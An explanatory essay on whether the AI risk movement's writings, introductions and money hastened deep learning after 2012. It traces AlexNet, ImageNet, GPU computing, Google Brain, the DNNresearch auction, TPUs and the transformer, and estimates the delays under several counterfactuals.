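# Would deep learning have advanced as fast after 2012 without the AI risk movement?

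## What exactly is being compared?

Deep learning is the method behind almost all of today's artificial intelligence. Engineers set up a very large mathematical function, feed it data, and let a computer adjust it until its outputs are good. Few companies used deep learning in 2012. By early 2026 ChatGPT, which is built on it, had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Forbes India's *Sam Altman*. Over the same years, a fairly small group of people who feared that advanced AI could be a catastrophe for humanity helped fund, found or staff DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. People who know the history well disagree about whether that help made AI arrive sooner, and by how much.

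The best-known claim that the AI risk movement sped up AI comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 3 February 2023 he posted on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The newsletter item Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023) reproduces the post. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. The credit was surprising because Yudkowsky had by then spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI would probably kill everyone, as TIME (2023) noted in a profile. Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

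The post is weak evidence because it is only two sentences long and Altman marked the main claim as his opinion. Later accounts, such as James Ball's *The end is nigh* (2025), repeat the claim without testing it. But Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have strong reason to wish the claim were false, support part of it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that they had introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major funder at a conference, and they listed this among the effects they now regard "with ambivalence or regret". An online *Book Review* that quotes the passage goes further and says the whole effort "backfired spectacularly".

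The opposite view is that somebody was going to build these systems regardless of who had read Yudkowsky, because the chips and the company money were available. Demand from video games funded ever cheaper graphics processors, which happen to suit deep learning, and Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu had the cash and the commercial reasons to use them. A forum discussion, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs …*, includes a mild version of this view in a quote from someone speaking for a funder and defending its grant to OpenAI. The speaker guessed that without OpenAI some other company would exist and do similar things, with less interest in the risks.

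Altman and the speaker could both be right, because Altman was describing who did what and the speaker was guessing at what would have happened otherwise.

### Networks, training and labs

A neural network is a function with a huge number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the result on. A single unit can do very little, but millions of them stacked in many layers (hence "deep") can turn the pixels of a photograph into the label "cat".

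The weights start out random, and training improves them. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would shrink the error, and adjusts each one a little in that direction. Then it repeats the process with more examples. Nobody writes the finished skill by hand. The LessWrong copy of the *Book Review* says of large language models (LLMs) that people know how to "grow an LLM, not how to craft one".

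A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, which is a word or part of one. To do this well across billions of pages, the network has to learn grammar, a lot of facts and some ability to follow an argument. A second, shorter phase of training then shapes how it answers. One technique for that phase, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce outputs that people rate higher.

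Because the skill comes out of the training, the amount of arithmetic matters a great deal. That amount is the training compute, and its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For language models a rule of thumb is six operations per weight per piece of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion pieces of text:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

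Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data with more compute. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of its time. Training such models now takes a great deal of money, which is one reason it matters who the funders were.

The main dates run as follows.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Fei-Fei Li's group releases ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs; Yudkowsky founds the blog LessWrong |
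| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| 2012 | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto, win the ImageNet contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others found OpenAI |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind modern language models |
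| 2019–2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many weights |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT on 30 November |
| 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Google merges DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain |
| 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download |
| 2026 | Musk's lawsuit against Altman brings internal OpenAI emails into the open; OpenAI's models reach GPT-6 |

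The order of events in this list doesn't show that each one caused the next. In his announcement of ChatGPT, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, Altman called it an early demo and "very much a research release". Forbes India nonetheless describes the enormous sums that big technology companies now put into data centres as inspired by OpenAI. That may be true, but those companies were also buying AI hardware before ChatGPT.

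### Who belongs to the movement

"AI risk movement" here means the people, organisations and donors who, from about 2000 on, said they were concerned that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity, together with their writings. Its oldest organisation is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded by Yudkowsky in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that he at first wanted to build AGI himself and turned to its dangers later. This helps explain how the same writings could frighten some readers and attract others to building AGI.

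At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. The movement also includes its donors. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, invested early in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million. The wider community around these people and groups was effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good per dollar or per hour, many of whose members came to see AI as the most pressing danger.

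It is harder to decide whether the people who started AI companies belonged to the movement. Scott Alexander claimed in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI safety proponents had started the best AI companies for safety reasons, but his own examples are mixed.

Legg is Alexander's best example. He wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before DeepMind existed, and he has long worried about the risk. But his supervisor was Marcus Hutter, an academic theorist of general intelligence, and with that training Legg might well have tried to build AGI without ever hearing of the Singularity Institute. Musk put money into DeepMind and co-founded OpenAI while warning loudly about extinction. Alexander attributes this to Musk's habit of doing cool-sounding things on impulse and regretting them later. Alexander admits that he never fully worked out Altman's reasons. Altman did say that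 AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that the humanitarian story was ever the main one. He describes OpenAI as "densely corporatized" from the start, with seed money from technology billionaires, Amazon and venture capitalists.

To judge the movement's effect on dates, we need to know whether these men would have done the same things without its arguments, introductions and money. We don't need to settle what they felt, because someone can share a fear without having got it from anyone else.

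### Three counterfactuals

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one stated thing had been absent and the rest of the world had been free to respond. If OpenAI had never existed, for example, its staff would have taken other jobs, investors would have funded other projects, and rivals would have noticed an opening. "Without the AI risk movement" can mean at least three different absences, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

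**(a) The movement and its writings never exist.** Nobody founds the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom never writes about superintelligence. Legg, Musk and Altman are just as ambitious, but they and their future employees don't read the movement's arguments about superintelligence, which could change their careers. Transformer describes Brockman as an avid reader of Yudkowsky before he helped to found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, as an early follower of the effective altruists. Still, the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, so a substitute literature might have grown up. This counterfactual also removes anything the movement did to slow AI down, so the net effect could go either way.

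**(b) The labs it helped to start do not exist, but their researchers work elsewhere.** The LessWrong user Vaniver proposed this baseline in 2020. Sutskever, for example, came to OpenAI from Google Brain, and under (b) he presumably stays at Google Brain or joins another well-funded group. The field has the same talent and ideas, but it loses whatever the labs added as organisations, such as putting the right people in one building or betting most of the budget on a single line of work.

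**(c) Only the movement's money is missing.** The founders have the same convictions and plans, but they don't get Tallinn's money, Open Philanthropy's grant, or the $500 million that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, under the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, invested in Anthropic. Some founders would have quickly found the money elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms, and some might have given up.

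Altman's post does not distinguish between these. Only (a) removes the effect of getting people interested in AGI. The same is probably true of Yudkowsky's part in the decision to start OpenAI, since he wrote in December 2022 that he could not remember ever meeting Altman, which suggests that his influence came through writings and other people. The help with DeepMind's funding is hard to place under any of the three. It consisted of an introduction to Peter Thiel, an investor few would count as a member of the movement, so on a strict reading (c) keeps his money while (a) removes the conference where the founders met him. Two people who agree on the facts of that meeting can therefore give different answers if one has (a) in mind and the other (c).

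### Delay

Once the absence is fixed, the quantity to estimate is the delay:

delay = date of the milestone in the counterfactual − actual date of the milestone

A positive delay means that the thing removed had sped up progress. The milestone has to be something that anyone could have reached, such as "a publicly available chatbot as capable as ChatGPT was at launch." "The release of ChatGPT" doesn't work as a milestone, because without OpenAI it never happens and the delay is infinite.

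An invented example shows how a real cause can leave almost no delay. A donor who fears AI pays for a new lab. In June 2020 the lab spends $10 million on computing and trains the first model to pass some hard test. A large company with no ties to the donor knows the same method, wants the same result and is willing to spend $9 million. The price of computing halves every 24 months. The company can afford the run as soon as the price has fallen by a tenth, and that takes

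24 × log₂(10 ÷ 9) ≈ 3.6 months

so it passes the test in September. The donor really did cause the June model, and a historian could trace each step from the cheque to the result. Take the donor away and the world gets the same capability less than four months later.

If the company will instead spend only $2.5 million, it has to wait for the price to halve twice, and the delay is four years. The donor did the same thing in both versions, but the versions differ in replaceability, meaning how readily and how soon someone else would have done the same thing. Replaceability can change quickly, even for a single kind of act. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he declined to put in more because AI had become too expensive and mainstream.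 So an investment that was hard to replace in 2010 may have been fairly easy to replace three years later.

The example also leaves out two effects that occur in real cases. Removing the lab lengthens the delay if the company knows the method only because the lab published it. Removing the lab shortens the delay if the lab had hired its best engineers away from the company, because the company would have kept them, and the result might even have come sooner.

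Delays also don't simply add up from one milestone to the next. Chips keep improving while an idea waits, so people who start late have better tools and can partly catch up. *WilliamKiely's Shortform* quotes Hassabis making this point against a ten-year moratorium on AI. He said chips and data centres would keep improving, and by the end of the moratorium a gifted programmer in a garage would have the power of a data centre. He may have overstated this, since companies would build fewer AI chips with no AI to run on them, but the same mechanism applies to the past. Losing a lab in 2010 might delay the next milestone by two years, but a milestone in 2022 by only a few months.

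An event is overdetermined when it had several causes, each sufficient to produce it at nearly the same time. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as "nearly". Someone who calls modern AI inevitable, given cheap chips and rich companies, has not said when it would have arrived, and could consistently accept a delay of ten years. Alexander was sure that the movement had created the leading labs, but he could not say whether their nearest rivals were four years behind or thirty. On Astral Codex Ten he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044, then said he had made the numbers up and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060.

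## Did the 2012 breakthrough owe anything to the AI risk movement?

Historians usually date the rise of deep learning from AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and the AI risk movement seems to have contributed nothing to AlexNet. If it had, it would have a share in almost everything that followed. The people who built AlexNet had other reasons for doing so, and the money that can be traced came from governments, universities, technology companies and people who bought computer games.

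Hansen Hsu's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), a short history from the Computer History Museum, attributes the timing of the breakthrough to two developments outside AI research. Neural networks already worked in the 1980s, but they couldn't consistently beat other methods until the web supplied far more data and graphics chips supplied far more computing power.

### Chips for games

A graphics processor, or GPU, draws a three-dimensional scene by doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU can do much of that in parallel too. Nvidia, which made its money from graphics cards for gamers, spent the 2000s making its chips easier to program for other jobs, and in 2007 it released CUDA, a programming system for that purpose. Nvidia paid for CUDA itself, and the obvious motive was to sell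 chips to more kinds of customer.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared how fast a gaming card, the GeForce GTX 280, and an ordinary dual-core processor could train neural networks. On their largest test network, with 45 million weights, the card worked through a million training examples in about 29 minutes, while the processor needed almost 35 hours. On a small network the card was only 13 times faster. Because the speedup was greater for bigger networks, the cards gave researchers a reason to build them.

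Getting this speed depended on limiting how much data moved on and off the card. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time, and moving the numbers took the rest. They therefore kept all the weights on the card during training and sent the examples over in large batches. With a more sparsely connected design, they could train a network of nearly 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. The earlier networks of this type that they listed had fewer than 4 million weights.

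The US military funded this work through its research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. The DARPA money came from a programme on transfer learning, or reusing what a system has learned on one task for another. Raina and colleagues cite a group that had used graphics chips before Stanford did, training convolutional networks to read documents in 2006, before CUDA existed.

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so it needs far fewer weights than a network that treats each pixel separately. Dan Cireșan and others at Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland trained one, called DanNet, on GPUs, and in 2011 it won four image recognition contests. Hsu thinks the datasets were too small for these wins to change the field of computer vision.

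### Photographs from the web

ImageNet solved the problem of dataset size. Fei-Fei Li started it in 2006, when most of her colleagues thought better algorithms mattered more than better data. She wanted pictures for every noun in English. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) described the first version in *ImageNet*. It had 3.2 million photographs in 5,247 categories, about a hundred times as many images as the well-labelled collections most vision researchers then used.

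Li's group took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each category, they entered the word and its synonyms into several image search engines, then repeated the search in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten was correct, so the group hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check whether each picture matched its category.

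Workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about fine distinctions, so the group collected several votes per picture. For each category, at least ten people first voted on each picture in a small sample, which the group used to work out how far to trust a given set of votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The group then collected votes on each remaining picture until they reached a set level of confidence. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the labels were right.

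Deng and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo for funding, and two of the students had fellowships. The team's stated aims were better image search, a resource for training vision systems, and a shared test for comparing them. The companies had obvious uses for all three. From 2010, Li's group ran a yearly contest using part of the collection, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images.

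### Two graphics cards in a bedroom

The people who knew how to train large neural networks were mostly academics who had stayed with the subject when it was out of fashion. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed that backpropagation, the standard way of calculating weight adjustments, could train networks with several layers. Hinton moved to the University of Toronto the next year, and Yann LeCun worked with him there as a young researcher. LeCun used backpropagation to train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits.

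From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is largely publicly funded, supported a small programme on neural networks. Hinton directed it, and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal took part. CIFAR funds basic science, and this programme studied how brains and machines perceive. The institute also gave its name to CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny images on which Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's students, first tested his GPU code.

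Ilya Sutskever, another of the students, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet let him test this. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who was unusually good at making code run fast on GPUs, to train a convolutional network on it. Hinton told Hsu that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent about a year adjusting and retraining it.

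Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network has eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional, and the last three connect every unit to every unit in the layer before. Its 60 million weights were too many to train on a single Nvidia GTX 580, a gaming card with 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half the network on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through 1.2 million images.

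Several smaller choices made this possible. Units that replace negative values with zero cut the number of training steps to a sixth in a test on a smaller network. The three researchers also needed to stop the network from memorising the training images. They trained it on random patches of each picture and mirror images of those patches, which gave more varied examples with almost no extra computation. They also used dropout, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues had just introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer for each training example, so that no unit can rely on particular other units being there.

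The amount of computing was small by later standards. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of an online textbook, starts from about a billion multiply-and-add steps for one picture. It multiplies this by three, because working out the corrections costs twice as much again, and by two, because each step is two operations. With 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes that gives

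10⁹ × 3 × 2 × (1.2 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Training GPT-3 took roughly half a million times as much computation as training AlexNet, Krizhevsky's 2012 network. The textbook puts AlexNet's training at well over a month on an ordinary processor of the time. With his two graphics cards, Krizhevsky could fit about sixty full runs into a year instead of fewer than twelve.

The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network's error was 18.2%, so the lead didn't depend on the averaging.

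### Speech recognition got there separately

Deep learning was already outperforming older methods in speech recognition before AlexNet. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) is a joint review by research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Speech recognisers of that time cut the sound into very short slices and used a statistical model to score how well each slice fitted each possible piece of a speech sound. The four groups replaced that model with a deep neural network and left most of the rest of the system unchanged.

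The first good results came in 2009 on TIMIT, a small standard test. TIMIT results often fail to carry over to harder tasks, but these did. On voice searches from Microsoft's Bing, the share of sentences the system got entirely right rose from 63.8% to 69.6%. On Switchboard, a standard test on recorded speech, the share of wrong words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, about as good as an older kind of system trained on nearly seven times as much speech. Google trained a network on about 5,870 hours of speech for its voice input.

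Before the 2012 contest, three large companies had seen deep learning beat their best methods on tasks that two of them already performed for customers. They were paying in-house researchers to develop it because they wanted voice search to work.

### Looking for the movement

None of the funders thanked in these papers belongs to the movement. Krizhevsky and colleagues name no funder in their paper, but this hardly matters because the hardware was cheap. A GTX 580 cost about $500 new, so a graduate student could afford two. The costly parts were chip design, years of academic salaries and the labelling of ImageNet, and other people had paid for those, so a rich donor who worried about AI would have had little to add.

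The people involved don't connect the breakthrough to the movement either. DeepMind already existed at the time of the contest, but nobody from there is an author of the AlexNet, ImageNet, Stanford or speech papers. The closest link is that Legg wrote his thesis at the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber ran his lab, a few years before Cireșan's contest wins. But the thesis was about the theory of intelligence and was no help in training convolutional networks on graphics cards.

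Sutskever tried ImageNet in 2011 because he expected more data to give better results. He later helped found OpenAI, and Hinton became one of the best-known people warning about AI in 2023, but these later events are not reasons to count either of them as a member of the AI risk movement in 2012.

This search could miss an influence, because authors thank their funders and seldom mention what they have been reading. Someone in Toronto may well have known Yudkowsky's essays. But the essays would have mattered only if they changed what the group worked on, and Hinton had already been training neural networks in Toronto for thirteen years when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. Without the movement and its writings, AlexNet would very probably have won the same contest in the same autumn, so the delay at this milestone is close to zero.

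### How long would the field have waited without AlexNet?

The older methods would not have matched AlexNet's result soon. On the images from the 2010 contest, their lowest error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.7% by the time Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote their paper, and AlexNet reduced it to 17.0%. Even if the older methods had made that 2.5-point improvement in only a year, at the same rate they would have needed over three more years to close the remaining 8.7-point gap.

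But other groups were already training convolutional networks on GPUs. DanNet had won its contests the year before, and Krizhevsky and colleagues note that their design somewhat resembles one of Cireșan's. In 2009, a German group was already working on running convolutional networks on GPUs, aiming to handle high-resolution photographs. Researchers could also scale up without graphics cards. *Building high level features*, from 2012, describes a very large network trained on frames from YouTube videos with a big cluster of ordinary computers.

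A rival would only have had to beat the older methods clearly, not match AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network with half as many filters, small enough for a single graphics card, had an error 1.2 percentage points higher. Leaving out one way of rescaling the units' outputs also raised the error by 1.2 points, and a simpler way of summarising neighbouring units raised it by 0.3. If those increases add up, a cruder network on one card would have had an error of about 20% on the 2010 images, still far below the older methods' 25.7%. Faster cards were coming too, and Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results from "simply waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

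The wait could have been longer for two reasons. First, a rival might not have had dropout, a technique from the same Toronto group. Without it, AlexNet memorised too much of its training data, though Krizhevsky and colleagues don't report how much accuracy it would have lost. A rival would have had to find another remedy or settle for a smaller network. Second, vision researchers were hard to convince. When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, LeCun called it a turning point, but many of the veterans in the room didn't believe it. A narrower win could have left the argument open for another year or two.

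ImageNet looks harder to replace than AlexNet. The only much larger collection that Deng and colleagues discuss had 80 million images, but they were tiny, and at most a quarter of them matched their labels. Without Li's project, even a very good network might have had no benchmark on which to show such a large lead. If ImageNet and its yearly contest had existed but AlexNet had not, a delay of one or two years seems most likely, because the next chances for a convincing win came in 2013 and 2014. That estimate is a judgement based on the state of the rival groups. Companies' interest would have been delayed less, since Microsoft, Google and IBM already had their speech results.

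## Why did the big technology companies invest?

The big technology companies paid for deep learning because it improved products they already had and because they feared that a rival would get further with it. The reasons they gave, in public and in private emails, had nothing to do with AI being dangerous. They funded researchers, chips and language software steadily from 2011 on, and very probably would have done so without the AI risk movement. There is much less evidence that any of them wanted to stake hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model before 2019.

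### Google Brain

Google's effort began in early 2011 with a chance meeting in an office kitchen. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had helped show that graphics cards could train neural networks quickly, was consulting for Google. He told Jeff Dean, one of the company's most admired engineers, about a small neural network project he had helped start with money from X, Google's laboratory for speculative ideas. Dean began spending a fifth of his working week on it, the share Google set aside for side projects (Lewis-Kraus, 2016, *The Great A.I. Awakening*).

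The project became Google Brain. In its own short history, *Brain*, the laboratory X says the team wanted to move neural networks from research into everyday products much faster. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) complained of bad translations and poorly transcribed speech, and suspected that much larger networks would do better. Most networks at the time had between 1 and 10 million connections.

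*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011) describes the experiment that made Brain famous. Le, Ranzato and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights to compress each image and then reconstruct it. The network was too big for a single computer, so they spread each copy over 169 machines. They trained five copies at once on different parts of the data, while central servers collected the adjustments and sent back updated weights. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

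The network first trained on unlabelled pictures, yet one of its units learned to respond to faces. That unit could distinguish faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, where always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. Another unit responded to cats, and newspaper coverage focused on that result. After further training on labelled pictures, the network put 15.8% of ImageNet photographs into the right one of 22,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

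Setting aside 1,000 machines for this was probably cheap for Google, but hardly any university could have done it. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) says that Google used to run its few unusually demanding applications "virtually for free" on spare capacity in its data centres. Lewis-Kraus thinks Brain's early gains came from these computers and from a few more staff, since most of the ideas had been around for decades. Brain still had fewer than ten people when it moved from X into Google's main research organisation in 2012, and according to the head of X, it had already paid for everything X had cost.

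### Bidding for three people

The next investment was in people. Days after the AlexNet paper came out in the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton received an email from Kai Yu, a researcher at Baidu, the Chinese search company. A Baidu vice president then offered $12 million for a few years' work by Hinton and his two students. Metz (2021) reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that other companies were calling too, and that Hinton guessed they would pay far more for a company than for three new employees. So he founded DNNresearch, with no products or plans for any, and auctioned it that December from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main conference, then called NIPS.

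Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid by email, and Hinton didn't tell them who else was bidding. Each new bid had to beat the last by at least a million dollars. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million. Hinton then stopped the auction and chose Google, because he cared more about finding the right home for the research than about getting a higher price. MIT Technology Review reports that Google had also tempted him with computing power, asking whether he would like to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's.

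An auction is unusually good evidence of how replaceable a buyer is, because it shows what the next buyer would have paid. Baidu must have offered about $43 million, since only two bidders were left and the price was rising $1 million at a time. Without Google, Hinton and his students would still have had a rich employer within weeks, though perhaps not Baidu, because Hinton's bad back kept him from flying to China. DeepMind was the only bidder with investors from the AI risk movement, and it dropped out early, so it had little effect on the price and did not affect who won.

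The auction also influenced Baidu, one of the losing bidders. Yu believed that bidding against the Americans had shown his superiors how much deep learning would matter. Baidu opened its Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, and in 2014 it hired Ng, who had left Google Brain at about the time Hinton arrived there. By the end of 2016, Ng was leading an AI team of 1,300 people at Baidu, according to Lewis-Kraus.

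In December 2013, a year after the auction, Facebook, which had not taken part in it, announced at the NIPS conference that Yann LeCun would run its new research centre (Braun 2014). Amazon set up a lab around the same time. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, phoned promising graduate students himself, and some starting salaries reached seven figures. Google also bought DeepMind in January 2014.

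There is no single total for all this spending. *Million-dollar babies* (*The Economist*, 2016) gives the closest figure, an estimate by the data firm Quid that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. This probably overstates spending on deep learning by including acquisitions across all of AI, and understates it by leaving out wages and computers.

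The first companies to invest in deep learning did so independently of the AI risk movement. By the time of the auction, Microsoft already had its speech results, Google Brain was more than a year old, and Yu had written to Hinton because of the AlexNet paper. Once two or three companies had started, imitation made the others follow faster, so we may learn little from the later decisions about what each company would have done alone.

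### A chip for voice search

Google's largest early commitment to hardware came from a forecast of demand for speech recognition. Google had considered special chips for its data centres since 2006 but had always decided that its spare capacity was enough. In 2013 Dean calculated that if everyone with an Android phone spoke to it for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognised their speech. He presented this to the executives in two slides.

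The forecast concerned inference, which is the use of a network after it has been trained. A trained network usually gives good enough answers when its weights are rounded to small whole numbers, and a circuit that multiplies small whole numbers takes much less space and energy than one that handles long decimals. Google's engineers therefore designed the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, around a grid of 65,536 simple multipliers that all work at once. They aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of graphics chips, and they designed, tested and installed the TPU in 15 months.

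Jouppi and colleagues found that the TPU ran Google's networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as the graphics chip and the ordinary processor that Google was using in the same period. They also report that in July 2016, plain multi-layer networks, including one for ranking search results, made up 61% of the TPUs' work, and networks for sequences such as sentences made up 29%. Convolutional networks made up only 5%, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. So DeepMind, the one lab inside Google with roots in the movement, accounted for a very small part of the demand for the chips.

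*TPU transformation*, a company history (Gartenberg, 2024), reports that Google expected to build fewer than 10,000 of its first TPU chips but built more than 100,000. According to the same history, the engineers realised in late 2014 that training had become the bottleneck. For the second version, they built a machine for training, with 256 chips wired closely together. Later language models needed this kind of hardware, and Google started developing it for its own product teams before OpenAI existed.

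### From translation to BERT

Google's language research had equally practical origins. A photograph has a fixed size, but sentences vary in length and their word order matters, so researchers couldn't simply apply the networks that worked for pictures to translation. Three papers released within about a week of each other in September 2014 solved much of this problem. Quoc Le, who had led the YouTube experiment, wrote one with two colleagues at Google, and academics in Canada and Germany wrote the others. Hinton had expected the work to take another five years.

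It took Google until 2016 to turn this into a product. Google Translate earned almost nothing, but half of the internet was in English and only about a fifth of the world's people could read it, so the company needed good translation to grow in countries such as India and China. The standard score for machine translation compares the output with human translations, and a gain of one point counted as very good. The new network gained seven points on English to French. When the team asked for more graphics processors, it got 2,000 in ten days. At first the system took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence, and only the TPUs made it fast enough to release.

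In June 2016, before Google had published anything about its new system, Baidu's researchers put out a paper with a similar design. Their scores were about the same as those Google had reached internally in February and March. Lewis-Kraus was in the building when the Google team discussed the paper, and one of them said it felt as though someone had been looking over their shoulders. Without Google, this research result would have come about four months later, though the delay would perhaps have been longer for a service that hundreds of millions of people could use.

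These translation networks were recurrent, which means that they processed a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. Each step needed the result of the one before, so a chip with thousands of multipliers spent much of its time idle, and the summary tended to lose words from far back. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, has no running summary. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the word "it" can draw directly on "trophy". During training, the network can do this for all the words at once, which suits graphics chips and TPUs well. The researchers tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French.

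BERT, which Google released in 2018, used the transformer to read text. Its designers hid about one word in seven and trained the network to guess the missing words from those on both sides. The text needed no labels, so any amount of it could be used for training. A short extra round of training could then adapt the network to a particular job, such as finding the answer to a question in a web page. Before BERT, engineers had usually built a separate system for each job. The larger version had 340 million weights.

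Google had an obvious use for such a model. High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google* summarises a talk in which Dean explained the company's interest by saying that it is hard to organise information without understanding what is in it. Google soon put BERT into its search engine. Google Brain's own page, *Make machines intelligent. Improve people’s lives*, traces BERT directly back through the transformer to the translation work of 2014.

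The movement did have some influence on BERT, however. OpenAI had released its first GPT model four months earlier, and the BERT paper used it as the main point of comparison. OpenAI had built GPT on the transformer, which Google had developed for its own reasons and with its own money and computers.

### Did Google want general AI?

Larry Page, who co-founded Google, told an audience at Stanford in May 2002 that the company would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to a book excerpt on the publisher O'Reilly's website. The Singularity Institute was then two years old and very little known, so Page probably didn't get the idea there. In 2016 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, believed that the company's future depended on something like artificial general intelligence. But his ambition was fairly modest, which Lewis-Kraus illustrates with a version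 of Google Maps that could take a spoken request to stop on the way to the airport to buy a present for a nephew.

The researchers were also open to larger networks. Dean and Ng pointed out in 2012 that an adult brain has around 100 trillion connections, so their billion-connection network had a lot of room to grow. That year, a Google employee wrote in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* that the team had moved well beyond the previous best just by using more computation.

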